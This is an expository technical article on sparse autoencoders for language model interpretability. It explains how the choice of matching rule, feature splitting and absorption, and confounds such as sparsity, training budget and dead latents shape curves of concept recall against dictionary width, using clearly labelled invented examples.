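# How the matching criterion changes measured concept recall as sparse dictionaries get wider

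## Dictionaries, concepts and the recall-versus-width curve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train to break the internal activations of a larger model, usually a language model, into parts that people can interpret. These activations are long vectors of numbers that the model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word). Researchers also call an SAE a dictionary because it rewrites each vector as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. They hope that each direction represents one recognisable thing, such as French text or words that start with S. One way to check is to list concepts in advance and count how many appear in the dictionary. The count depends on the dictionary's size and on the rule for deciding whether a concept appears in it.

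### How a sparse autoencoder works

The dictionary needs many directions because a network can represent more features than its activation vector has dimensions, by letting the features' directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents this overlap, called superposition, as the proposed explanation for neurons that respond to several features. Examining such neurons one by one is unlikely to isolate the features, so an SAE learns their directions instead.

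It has two halves. The encoder turns an activation vector $a$ into a list $z$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero, and the decoder turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{a}$ of the original:

$$z = \sigma(Ea + b_E), \qquad \hat{a} = Dz + b_D$$

Here $E$ and $D$ are matrices of learned weights, $b_E$ and $b_D$ are learned offsets, and $\sigma$ is a function that sets small or negative values to zero. Each entry of $z$ belongs to one latent, which fires when that entry is above zero. The latent's row of $E$ determines when it fires, and its column of $D$ is the direction it then adds to the reconstruction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this unit a "latent" and use "feature" for the idealised concept inside the model, which a latent may or may not capture. The distinction matters here because measuring concept recall requires matching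 latents to features.

In the basic design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before they compare newer ones, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss. The second adds up the entries of $z$, which pushes most of them to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. Neither term refers to human concepts. Later designs enforce sparsity differently. A TopK SAE keeps only the $K$ largest entries for each input, a BatchTopK SAE keeps an average of $K$ entries per input across a batch, and a JumpReLU SAE learns a firing threshold for each latent.

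Width is the number of latents in the dictionary. Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model used in much of this research, has activation vectors with 2,304 dimensions. A dictionary of 16,384 latents therefore has about seven latents per dimension, and one with a million has more than 400. L0 is the average number of latents active on one input, so a lower L0 means a sparser code. Researchers mostly work with an L0 between 20 and 200, whatever the width.

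Neither number means much without the other. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with an L0 of 1 could in theory reconstruct every activation perfectly and still offer no insight into the model. Too low an L0 also changes what the latents represent. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) demonstrates this in a toy setting with five known features, two of which are active on average. When the features were correlated, an SAE held to an L0 of 1.8 mixed one feature into the latents for the other four. The mixing grew with the correlation and did not occur when the features were uncorrelated.

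### Concept recall and example recall

For testing purposes a concept is a property with labelled positive and negative examples. Chanin and colleagues use the first letter of a token, which gives 26 concepts. Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, among them a person's profession, the sentiment of a product review and the programming language of a piece of code. Given a list of $C$ concepts, a dictionary of width $W$ and a matching rule $m$, concept recall is

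$$R_m(W) = \frac{\text{number of concepts that } m \text{ counts as found at width } W}{C}$$

The recall-versus-width curve plots $R_m(W)$ against $W$. The subscript $m$ is necessary because a dictionary's concept recall is undefined until a matching criterion is chosen.

Example recall is the share of a single concept's positive examples on which one latent (or one group of latents) fires. A "starts with S" latent that fires on 95 of 100 S-words has an example recall of 0.95. Concept recall is measured over the whole dictionary, so it is 20/26, or 0.77, when 20 of the 26 letters have a passing latent.

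"Recall" can mean either example recall or the share of concepts found. Chanin and colleagues use it for example recall in their plots. The share of concepts found often goes by another name. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) call it "recovery" in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*. Their experiment used synthetic data with 128 known features and required an alignment of 0.9. TopK SAEs recovered 98.4% of the features at $K=20$ and 23.4% at $K=50$, so sparsity can also have a large effect on the share found.

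Example recall alone is a poor test of a latent, since a latent that fires on everything scores 1. Precision supplies the other half: it is the share of a latent's firings that fall on positive examples. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{example recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{example recall}}$$

and is high only when both are. Chanin and colleagues chose it because L0 trades one against the other. In the dictionaries they examined, a low L0 tended to give latents with high precision and low example recall, and a high L0 the reverse.

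### The four parts of a matching criterion

A matching criterion involves four decisions: how to select latents for a concept, how many to combine, which score to compute, and what threshold the score must pass.

Researchers often select a latent by first training a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the model's activations on labelled examples. Chanin and colleagues then choose the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with the probe's weight vector. Karvonen and colleagues select latents without a probe, ranking them by how much their mean activation differs between positive and negative examples. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, a study of image models, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) compute F1 for every latent and keep the one that scores highest. The choice of method may not matter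 much when one latent stands out. On the first-letter task, Chanin and colleagues got nearly identical F1 scores when they replaced cosine similarity with a k-sparse probe at k=1.

A k-sparse probe is a linear classifier for a concept that may use only k latents, so k=1 tests a single latent and a larger k tests a small group. The group's size need not be fixed in advance. Chanin and colleagues treat an extra latent as part of the concept if it raises the probe's F1 by more than 0.03. This threshold determines how many latents enter the group, not whether the concept counts as found. Klotz and colleagues add latents one at a time, count the concept as present when any latent in the group fires, and stop when F1 no longer improves.

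The same latents can be judged differently under different scores. Klotz and colleagues reduce each latent to on or off before computing F1, while Karvonen and colleagues train a classifier on the activation values and measure its accuracy on held-out text. A latent that fires weakly on most inputs and strongly on the concept has poor precision when reduced to on or off, but a classifier can learn a cut-off above the weak activations and do well. Klotz and colleagues deliberately discard activation strength because they regard a latent that encodes several concepts at different strengths as insufficiently disentangled.

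Many papers report a mean over concepts without applying a threshold. Klotz and colleagues average F1 over their annotated attributes, then subtract the score of an untrained SAE. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) gives mean probe accuracy over 113 tasks. Such a mean can move in the opposite direction from concept recall. Suppose there are ten concepts and the pass mark is an F1 of 0.8. A narrow dictionary scores 0.78 on all ten, while a wider one scores 0.85 on five and 0.60 on the rest. The mean falls from 0.78 to 0.725, but concept recall rises from 0 to 0.5. If most concepts instead score just above the pass mark, a drop of 0.02 on each barely lowers the mean but greatly reduces concept recall. Converting a published mean into concept recall requires the score for each concept.

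### Splitting, absorption and hedging

A general concept's score can change with dictionary width for reasons that have little to do with whether the dictionary carries the information. Researchers distinguish three such effects.

In feature splitting, several more specific latents in a wider dictionary replace a single latent from a narrower dictionary. For example, a "starts with L" latent may split into one latent for uppercase "L" and another for lowercase "l". Chanin and colleagues found such a pair in a dictionary of 16k latents, where moving from k=1 to k=2 raised the probe's F1 by around 0.08. If half the L-tokens are lowercase and each latent detects its own half perfectly, each has a precision of 1, an example recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Together they reach an F1 of 1. With a pass mark of 0.8, the concept therefore counts as recalled only if the matching rule allows two latents.

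Feature absorption is harder to see. A general latent fails to fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent carries the general direction there. In another 16k dictionary, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that looked like a "starts with S" detector, with an F1 of 0.81, but did not fire on the token "short". A latent for the word "short" fired instead. Its decoder direction was only about a fifth as similar to the "starts with S" probe as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Switching off the "short" latent damaged the model's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent did. After the researchers removed the S component from the "short" latent, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

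A dictionary with one clean latent for each idea has to fire two latents on the word "short", but a dictionary that has folded the S direction into its "short" latent gets the same reconstruction by firing only that latent. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a general feature and a specific one that never occurs without it. They vary the degree of absorption, $\delta$, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The reconstruction error stays at zero, while the expected sparsity penalty is $p_{11}(2-\delta) + p_{10}$, where $p_{11}$ is the probability that both features occur and $p_{10}$ is the probability that the general one occurs alone. The penalty falls as $\delta$ rises, so training pushes $\delta$ upwards.

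Absorption lowers example recall but does not change precision. Allowing a second latent helps less with absorption than with a split, because the "short" latent recovers only one word, and the next missing word may have its own latent.

In feature hedging, a dictionary with fewer latents than there are underlying features mixes correlated features into one latent, because reconstructing two features imperfectly gives a lower loss than reconstructing one perfectly. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, found an example by adding one latent to a trained dictionary of 8,192 and continuing the training, with an unextended copy as a control. The new latent came to fire on CSS files (style sheets) in web pages. Its direction shrank most in an existing latent for "rel", an HTML attribute used mainly to link such files. That latent had previously carried some of the CSS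 feature as well. They measured much worse hedging in narrow dictionaries, but still found some at 65,536 latents, the widest they tried.

So a narrower dictionary suffers less absorption and more hedging. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to keep the general latents without giving up width. They had seen the problem in dictionaries of different sizes for a small model of children's stories. At 300 latents one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names, and at 1,000 its counterpart had stopped firing on "Lily", which now had a latent to itself. A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents and adds up the reconstruction losses of nested subsets,

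$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{n \in \mathcal{N}} \lVert a - \hat{a}_n \rVert_2^2 + \alpha \mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where $\hat{a}_n$ is the reconstruction from the first $n$ latents only, $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of subset sizes and the last term is an auxiliary loss common to many SAEs. The first few latents must do a tolerable job alone, so they have to stay general, and a gap at "Lily" would cost them. The price, according to the hedging study by Chanin and colleagues, is that the inner subsets are themselves very narrow dictionaries and hedge accordingly.

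### The open dictionaries and the question they raise

Two public collections of SAEs supply much of the material for recall-versus-width curves. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, provides JumpReLU SAEs for every layer and sub-layer of the 2B and 9B versions of Gemma 2. At three layers of each model it includes a series of widths from 16k to 1M, though the widest dictionaries were also trained on more data. The SAEBench suite of Karvonen and colleagues has over 200 SAEs of seven designs, including Matryoshka, at widths of 4k, 16k and 65k. They were trained on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B and a middle layer of Pythia-160M, a much smaller open model. The suite covers a narrower range of widths but allows comparisons between designs, which Gemma Scope does not.

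Such series can be used to test whether a wider dictionary holds more or fewer of a known list of concepts. Extra latents make room for features that a narrow dictionary left out or hedged, and even very wide dictionaries still seem to miss some. But extra latents also give training more opportunities to split and absorb the general features that were already there. Which effect is larger will depend partly on the list. Rare and specific concepts, such as the names of small towns, stand to gain from width. The 26 first letters are about the least favourable list one could choose, because each letter is a general concept that covers many specific words, any of which may get its own latent.

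## How the same dictionaries give a rising, a flat and a falling curve

The following example uses two concepts and invented numbers to show how much the list and the matching rule matter. Concept A is common, with 1,000 positive tokens in the test text, and could be a first letter. Concept B is rare, with only 20, and could be the name of a small town. Three dictionaries of the same design but different widths process the same text. As width grows, the number of concepts found falls under one rule, stays level under another and rises under a third.

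### An invented example with two concepts

In the narrow dictionary, one latent fires on 900 of A's tokens and on 100 others. The best latent for B fires on 1,000 tokens, including all 20 of B's.

In the middle dictionary, A's latent has split in two. Each half fires on 450 A tokens and 20 others, and the halves have no tokens in common. B's best latent now fires on 100 tokens, again including all 20 B tokens.

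The wide dictionary adds absorption. Each half of A still fires on 250 A tokens, with 10 false firings. Another 40 latents are each specific to one word, and each fires on 10 A tokens and nothing else. Neither half of A fires on those tokens. B has its own latent, with 18 true firings and 2 false ones.

With $t$ true firings, $f$ false firings and $P$ positive tokens, F1 simplifies to

$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{t + f + P}$$

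One half of A in the middle dictionary has an F1 of 900/1,470, or 0.61. If a rule joins latents by OR, the group fires whenever any member fires, so $t$ and $f$ become group totals. The two halves together have 900 true and 40 false firings, for an F1 of 0.93. In the wide dictionary, the best group of three is both halves and one word latent. It has 510 true and 20 false firings, for an F1 of 0.67.

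| Invented scores | Narrow | Middle | Wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, best single latent: precision | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| A, best single latent: example recall | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
| A, best single latent: F1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.40 |
| A, up to three latents joined by OR: F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| A, all of its latents joined by OR: F1 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| B, best single latent: precision | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
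| B, best single latent: example recall | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| B, best single latent: F1 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.90 |

All three dictionaries cover 900 A tokens, but the number of latents sharing those tokens rises from one to two to 42. Whether A has disappeared from the wide dictionary therefore depends on what the dictionary is for. An engineer can no longer monitor A by watching one latent, but can still get the information by combining latents. B's improvement is less ambiguous, because the narrow dictionary has no latent that separates B from 980 unrelated tokens.

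### Counting the concepts found

These are the numbers of concepts found, out of two, under five rules:

| Rule | Narrow | Middle | Wide | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One latent, example recall at least 0.9 | 2 | 1 | 1 | falls |
| One latent, F1 at least 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | flat |
| One latent, F1 at least 0.7 | 1 | 0 | 1 | dips |
| One latent, precision at least 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 2 | rises |
| Up to three latents, F1 at least 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 2 | rises |

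The example-recall rule gives a falling curve because A fails as soon as it splits. B passes at every width, even in the narrow dictionary, where 98% of its latent's firings are unrelated to B. The perfect count at the narrow width is therefore too high, which is one reason to subtract chance matches.

The precision rule has the opposite fault. Splitting and absorption take true firings away from a general latent without adding false ones, so A passes throughout. A would still pass in the wide dictionary if both its halves vanished, because each word latent has a precision of 1, even though it covers only 1% of the concept and has an F1 of 0.02.

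Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate both faults with a neuron that fires on pets. Their six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. All of the neuron's firings fall on animals, so its precision for "animal" is 1, although it misses half of them. It also fires on every dog, so its example recall for "dog" is 1, although it fires on the cat too. (They swap the two names, because they ask how well the concept predicts the neuron's firing.)

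They then turned the idea into two tests. One removes half of a concept's positive labels at random, and the other adds labels that do not belong. A reliable score should drop in both cases. Only five of the 18 scores they examined, including F1, passed both tests. Precision and example recall each failed at least one.

F1 passes those tests but still has the problem in the second row of the table. With a pass mark of 0.5, the narrow and middle dictionaries contain only A, and the wide one contains only B. The count is 1 at every width, so a reader who saw only the curve would conclude that width makes no difference. Publishing the list of concepts found at each width, as well as the count, would show that B had replaced A. Averaging the scores would not show this, because mean single-latent F1 is 0.47, 0.47 and 0.65, which suggests that the dictionary stays the same and then improves.

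Moving the pass mark to 0.7 produces a dip, because at the middle width A has already split and B is not yet specific enough. Changing the score can have the same effect even if the nominal pass mark stays the same. Intersection over union (IoU), another of the five scores that passed, is the number of tokens that belong to both the latent and the concept, divided by the number that belong to either. It equals $F_1/(2-F_1)$, so it ranks latents exactly as F1 does, but an IoU of 0.5 corresponds to an F1 of 0.67. Requiring an IoU of at least 0.5 therefore gives 1, 0, 1, where the F1 rule gives 1, 1, 1.

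### Group size and the mix of concepts

Allowing three latents barely keeps A on the list in the wide dictionary, where its F1 has fallen from 0.93 to 0.67. With a pass mark of 0.7, the three-latent rule would give 1, 1, 1, again with B replacing A.

A simple case shows how long a larger group can postpone the loss. Suppose a concept splits into $m$ equal parts, each with its own latent and no false firings, and the rule may join $k$ of them. The group's example recall is $k/m$ and its precision is 1, so

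$$F_1 = \frac{2k}{m+k}, \qquad \text{which reaches a pass mark } \tau \text{ when } m \le \frac{2-\tau}{\tau}\,k$$

At a pass mark of 0.5 the limit is $m = 3k$, so a single latent can pass after a split into three parts, a group of three after a split into nine, and a group of ten after a split into 30. At 0.7 a single latent fails after any equal split, and a group of three passes only up to five parts. Any fixed group size eventually fails if wider dictionaries keep dividing the concept. A rule with no limit on group size avoids this (A's F1 with all 42 latents is 0.94), but it also gives unrelated latents more chances to match by accident.

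The result also depends on how a rule joins latents. Joining them by OR can only add firings, so it helps with A, whose latents are too specific, but not with B, whose latent in the narrow dictionary is too broad. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) joins latents by AND, so a group fires only where all its members do. Two broad latents that overlap mainly on B could then match B. But the latents for the two halves of A never fire together, so a group that joined them by AND would never fire.

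How much each curve moves depends on the list of concepts. Suppose a share $s$ of the listed concepts are common and behave like A, while the rest are rare and behave like B. Under the single-latent rule with F1 of at least 0.5, concept recall is then $s$ at the narrow and middle widths and $1-s$ at the wide one. If nine in ten concepts are common, recall falls from 0.9 to 0.1 at the wide width. If only one in ten is common, recall rises from 0.1 to 0.9, so the same dictionaries and the same rule can support opposite conclusions about width.

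The list has less effect on the curves under the other rules. The example-recall curve is 1, $1-s$, $1-s$, so it cannot rise whatever the mix. The precision curve is $s$, $s$, 1, so it cannot fall. A rising precision curve is therefore weak evidence that wider dictionaries are better for general concepts, and a falling example-recall curve is weak evidence that wider dictionaries have lost information.

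### Why training produces absorption

The example assumes that general latents in the wide dictionary do not fire on particular words. Chanin and colleagues showed with a toy model that training can produce this even when all the features are known and easy to separate. They used four features with perpendicular directions in a 50-dimensional space, each with a strength of 1 whenever it fired. Feature 0 fired on 25% of inputs and the other three on 5% each. The SAE had four latents, one for each feature, so the result could not be due to having too few or too many latents.

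When the features fired independently, the SAE learned all four perfectly. The researchers then changed one thing: feature 1 could now fire only when feature 0 did, just as a token can be "short" only if it starts with S. Feature 1 still fired on 5% of inputs overall. After training on this data, the two related latents looked like this:

| Latent | When the encoder makes it fire | Direction the decoder adds |
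|---|---|---|
| For feature 0 | feature 0 is present and feature 1 is absent | feature 0 |
| For feature 1 | feature 1 is present | feature 0 plus feature 1 |

The latents for features 2 and 3 were unaffected.

The latent for feature 0, the general feature, now fires on 20% of inputs when it should fire on 25%. Its precision is still 1, but its example recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89, so a rule with a pass mark of 0.9 on F1 would miss only this feature. A rule with the same pass mark on the cosine similarity between decoder directions and true features would miss only feature 1, the specific one. The latent for feature 1 points halfway between two features and has a cosine similarity of about 0.71 with its own, while the latent for feature 0 still has a cosine similarity of 1.

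The loss explains why training arrives at this solution. In their proof that absorption lowers the sparsity penalty, Chanin and colleagues vary the degree of absorption $\delta$ through these weights, where $v_0$ and $v_1$ are the directions of the two features:

$$\text{encoder: } e_0 = v_0 - \delta v_1,\quad e_1 = v_1 \qquad\quad \text{decoder: } d_0 = v_0,\quad d_1 = v_1 + \delta v_0$$

When both features are present, the input is $v_0 + v_1$. The first latent then fires at $1-\delta$ and the second at 1, and the reconstruction is

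$$(1-\delta)\,v_0 + (v_1 + \delta v_0) = v_0 + v_1$$

This is exact for every value of $\delta$, but the two activations add up to only $2-\delta$. In the toy model, the two features occur together on 5% of inputs and feature 0 occurs alone on 20%. The average penalty, before multiplying by $\lambda$, therefore falls from 0.30 with no absorption to 0.25 with full absorption.

Part of that saving arises because the direction $d_1$ can grow longer, so a smaller activation produces the same output. Many SAEs prevent this by fixing every decoder direction at length 1. The second latent must then fire at $\sqrt{2}$ under full absorption, and the average penalty is about 0.27. This is still below 0.30, so the penalty favors absorption.

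SAEs without a sparsity penalty have a similar incentive. Chanin and colleagues trained a BatchTopK SAE on 12 features, including one such pair. They limited the SAE to an average of two active latents per input, but the firing rates they chose imply an average of 2.14 active features. If one latent can stand for both members of the pair, the average number of latents needed falls to 1.90, which is within the limit. The SAE learned clear absorption, which gave it a better reconstruction for the same number of active latents.

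Absorption does not always stop the general latent from firing. When Chanin and colleagues let the strength of feature 0 vary slightly, its latent fired at 1.00 when feature 0 occurred alone and at 0.22 when both features occurred at full strength. It stopped firing only when feature 0 was weaker, for example at 0.75. They call this partial absorption. The 0.22 counts as a success if any activation above zero is treated as a firing, but as a miss if the cut-off is 0.5, so two researchers could report different example recall for the same latent.

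The conflict between sparsity and hierarchy extends beyond the toy model. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, derives a condition that any optimal dictionary must satisfy if training minimises reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The condition limits the angles between latents' directions, based on how widely the other latents' activations range when one latent is off. If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, its activation is always zero when "dog" is off, so the range is a single point and the condition can be met only if the two directions coincide.

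An optimal dictionary therefore cannot have a "labrador" latent nested inside a "dog" latent. It can split "dog" into breeds, or it can keep a "dog" latent that does not fire on labradors. Either way, the latents are mutually exclusive, and Dorrell treats absorption as a form of splitting in which one latent covers what the more specific ones don't. The wide dictionary in the invented example has this structure, since its 42 latents divide A's tokens without overlap.

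Dorrell's condition applies to an idealised dictionary whose activations need not come from a simple encoder. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reaches a compatible result by a different argument, proving that hierarchical concepts produce absorption patterns that are partial minima of the training loss. At a partial minimum, adjusting the encoder alone or the decoder alone cannot lower the loss. In the paper's example, one latent responds to Border Collies and another to the remaining three breeds. Careful training may therefore fail to remove absorption once it has appeared.

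A wider dictionary can divide a concept among more latents. If two perpendicular latents each fire at 1 on some input, a third latent that points straight at that input can replace both with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, giving the same reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Dorrell shows that, with enough latents, an optimal solution has one latent for each data point, except that inputs in the same direction from the decoder's offset can share one. No fixed-size group of latents could recover a common concept from such a dictionary. The guarantee needs a number of latents on the order of the square of the number of data points, which Dorrell calls unrealistic. The result shows which way the loss pushes a wide dictionary, but doesn't establish how far any real dictionary has moved that way.

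The 40 word latents in the example fire only on A, but real absorbing latents also fire outside their concept. In SAEs trained on Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and colleagues found that about half of the tokens on which absorbing latents fired did not start with the letter in question. If each of the 40 latents also fired on ten tokens outside A, its precision would be 0.5 and it would fail the precision rule by itself. The F1 of all 42 latents together would fall from 0.94 to 0.78, so even a rule with no limit on group size would recover A less well from the wide dictionary than from the narrow one.

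## Choosing dictionaries that differ only in width

The three dictionaries in the invented example differed only in width, but real dictionaries usually differ in other ways too. A wider one may be less sparse, less fully trained or partly unused, and each of these can raise or lower concept recall by itself. Before choosing a matching rule, a researcher therefore needs a series of dictionaries that differ as little as possible in anything but width.

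### What the open suites hold fixed

SAEBench's dictionaries come closer than Gemma Scope's to differing only in width. Karvonen and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, with the same learning rate and batch size. For each design and width, they targeted six values of L0, each double the last.

A third set of dictionaries is narrower but includes repeated runs. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied how far dictionaries agree when trained from different random starting weights (seeds). They trained six SAE designs and their own method, which replaces the encoder with a separate optimisation for each input. Each setting has three seeds, and the trained weights are public.

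| | SAEBench | Gemma Scope | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models and layers | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12; Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layers 5, 12 and 19; Gemma-2-9B, layers 9, 20 and 31 | GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M, layer 9; two image models |
| Widths | 4k, 16k, 65k | 16k to 1M | 3,072, 6,144 and 12,288 |
| Designs | seven | JumpReLU | six SAE designs and one other method |
| L0 | targets of 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640 | varies, with no exact setting | about 32, 64 and 128 |
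| Training text | 500M tokens at every width | more for the widest | 500M tokens at every width (language models) |

In a post that accompanies SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues warn that its dictionaries are not directly comparable with those from Gemma Scope, because the two suites differ in training text, number of tokens and context length. Joining the 4k dictionary from SAEBench to the 1M dictionary from Gemma Scope would give a longer curve, but any of these differences could cause a jump in concept recall between the suites.

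### Sparsity changes with width

The designer of a TopK SAE sets its L0 directly. In most other designs, L0 depends on the strength of a sparsity penalty, and the same penalty gives a different L0 at different widths. Choi and colleagues used a penalty of 0.00008 for three ReLU SAEs (the basic design) on Pythia-160M, and L0 rose with width from 55 to 61 to 64. Elsewhere, they often had to raise the penalty with width to keep L0 near its target.

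A higher L0 tends to raise example recall and lower precision. Chanin and colleagues saw this trade-off in the 16k and 65k Gemma Scope SAEs, which cover every layer of Gemma-2-2B. On the first-letter task, mean F1 was highest at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. Absorption probably explains part of the pattern, since Karvonen and colleagues found less of it at higher L0.

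If the wider dictionary also has a higher L0, its latents will tend to have higher example recall and lower precision than width alone would give them. Example recall will then fall less with width, and precision will rise less, than they would if L0 were held fixed. The extra L0 can raise or lower F1, depending on whether the dictionary's L0 is below or above the value at which F1 peaks.

Chanin and colleagues caution against reading an "optimal" L0 from their averages, because results vary by letter. The same caution applies to comparing widths, because two dictionaries of different widths with the same L0 may be on opposite sides of the peak for a particular letter. A researcher should therefore keep the scores for each concept at each L0.

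### Matching L0 in practice

One solution is to estimate what each width would score at a common L0. Take the two dictionaries of that width whose L0 values, $L_1$ and $L_2$, lie on either side of the chosen value $L^*$, and weight their scores $S$ by distance on a logarithmic scale:

$$S(L^*) = (1-w)\,S(L_1) + w\,S(L_2), \qquad w = \frac{\log L^* - \log L_1}{\log L_2 - \log L_1}$$

For example, the ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M can be compared at a common L0 of 60. The narrowest width has dictionaries at L0 values of 55 and 126, so $w$ is 0.10 and the estimate depends mostly on the first. The widest has dictionaries at 33 and 64, so $w$ is 0.90 and the estimate depends mostly on the second. It is best to interpolate each concept's score before applying the pass mark, because concept recall jumps whenever a concept crosses the mark. Extrapolating beyond the available L0 values is unsafe when a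 score rises and then falls as L0 increases.

The alternative is to plot score against L0 for each width and compare the whole curves. If the wide dictionary's curve is higher throughout the shared range, the choice of L0 does not affect the conclusion. If the curves cross, the effect of width depends on sparsity, and a single recall-versus-width curve would hide this. Comparing each width at its own best L0 is useful for finding out how well each width can perform, but it favours whichever width has more dictionaries to choose from.

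No matching method can hold everything else constant. Karvonen and colleagues found that replacing a model's activations with a dictionary's reconstructions generally preserved more of the model's performance when the dictionary was wider. Matching dictionaries on preserved performance instead of L0 would require making the wider one sparser, which would bring back the L0 confound. For concept recall, it seems reasonable to fix L0 and treat better reconstruction as part of the effect of width.

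Averaging over a range of L0 is riskier than either method. The main scaling figure in SAEBench gives each design and width the mean of all its results with an L0 between 40 and 200. Karvonen and colleagues say that the figure is for viewing trends with width and not for comparing designs, since the designs have different L0 values within the range. Widths can differ in the same way. Here is an invented case in which precision falls by 0.1 each time L0 doubles and does not depend on width at all:

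| L0 target | Narrow: actual L0 | Narrow: precision | Wide: actual L0 | Wide: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 38 | 0.81 | 42 | 0.79 |
| 80 | 76 | 0.71 | 84 | 0.69 |
| 160 | 152 | 0.61 | 168 | 0.59 |

The narrow dictionary with an L0 of 38 falls just outside the range, so the narrow mean is 0.66 over only the last two rows, while the wide mean is 0.69 over all three. Width appears to improve precision by 0.03, although the wide dictionary scores lower in every row and width has no effect. Anyone who uses the averaged figure should also check the results at each sparsity, which SAEBench publishes. The problem is smallest for TopK designs, which let users target an L0 directly.

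### Training budget

When every width is trained on the same number of tokens, each latent in a wider dictionary gets fewer activations to learn from. With $T$ tokens, a latent in a dictionary of width $W$ fires on average $T \times L_0 / W$ times during training. In SAEBench at an L0 of 80, that is about 9.8 million times for a latent in a 4k dictionary and about 610,000 times for one in a 65k dictionary. Equalising compute instead would make the gap larger, because training compute grows in proportion to width and the 65k dictionary would get only a sixteenth as many tokens as the 4k one.

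Karvonen and colleagues tested whether 500 million tokens were enough by scoring some of their 16k dictionaries at several points during training. Many scores had reached most of their final level by 50 million tokens and improved slowly after that. They add that training on more tokens may still be worthwhile, especially for wider dictionaries, so the 16k result does not show that 500 million tokens are enough at 65k.

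The direction of the error depends on whether the listed concepts are rare or general. Undertraining lowers measured recall of rare concepts at the largest widths, because the latents that would have specialised have not finished doing so. It may raise recall of general concepts at those widths, since Karvonen and colleagues report that absorption increases with training time. Gemma Scope has the opposite imbalance. Its widest dictionaries were trained on extra text, which gave them more time both to learn rare concepts and to absorb general ones.

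SAEBench includes checkpoints saved during training for TopK and ReLU SAEs at both 16k and 65k on Gemma-2-2B, so readers can test directly whether training budget affects the comparison. If concept recall has levelled off at 16k but is still changing at 65k, the gap between the two widths is partly due to the training budget.

### Dead latents

Some latents never fire after training. These dead latents count towards a dictionary's width but do nothing, so the real difference between two dictionaries can be much smaller than their labels suggest. Choi and colleagues give a striking case, ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 Small at an L0 of about 32:

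| Width | Dead latents (mean of three seeds) | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 6 | 3,066 |
| 6,144 | 845 | 5,299 |
| 12,288 | 7,243 | 5,045 |

The widest dictionary has slightly fewer working latents than the middle one, but a curve plotted against nominal width would show the last step as a doubling. TopK SAEs on the same model had no dead latents at any of the three widths, and the ReLU SAEs had far fewer dead latents at an L0 of about 128.

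Dead latents tend to flatten the curve. They leave less spare capacity for rare concepts and fewer latents that could split or absorb a general concept. In Karvonen and colleagues' first release, ReLU SAEs appeared to have less absorption than newer designs. After the team improved the training method, ReLU SAEs had the most absorption, and the team now believes that a high share of dead latents explains the earlier result.

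Plotting concept recall against the number of live latents only partly solves the problem. A dictionary that lost more than half its latents in training may differ in other ways from one with 5,000 latents that lost few of them. The count of live latents also depends on the amount of test text. Choi and colleagues used 20 million tokens for their language models, and a latent for something too rare to appear in that text could be wrongly counted as dead. Wide dictionaries probably have more such latents, so a short test text will overstate how many they lost.

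### Layer and design

The effect of width can vary between layers of the same model. When Karvonen and colleagues trained sparse probes on Gemma-2-2B, wider dictionaries were strictly worse in early layers, but results were mixed in later ones. They suggest this may be because later layers have more abstract features. Averaging the 16k Gemma Scope dictionaries over all 26 layers, but the 1M dictionaries over only the three layers that have them, would therefore partly compare layers rather than widths. Drawing one curve for each layer and averaging only over layers that have every width avoids this problem.

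Results may not carry over to another model either. Karvonen and colleagues found substantially different patterns on Pythia-160M in the tests that use labelled concepts, and they suspect the smaller model represents those concepts less well. If a concept is weak in the model's activations, its absence from a dictionary is weak evidence about the effect of width.

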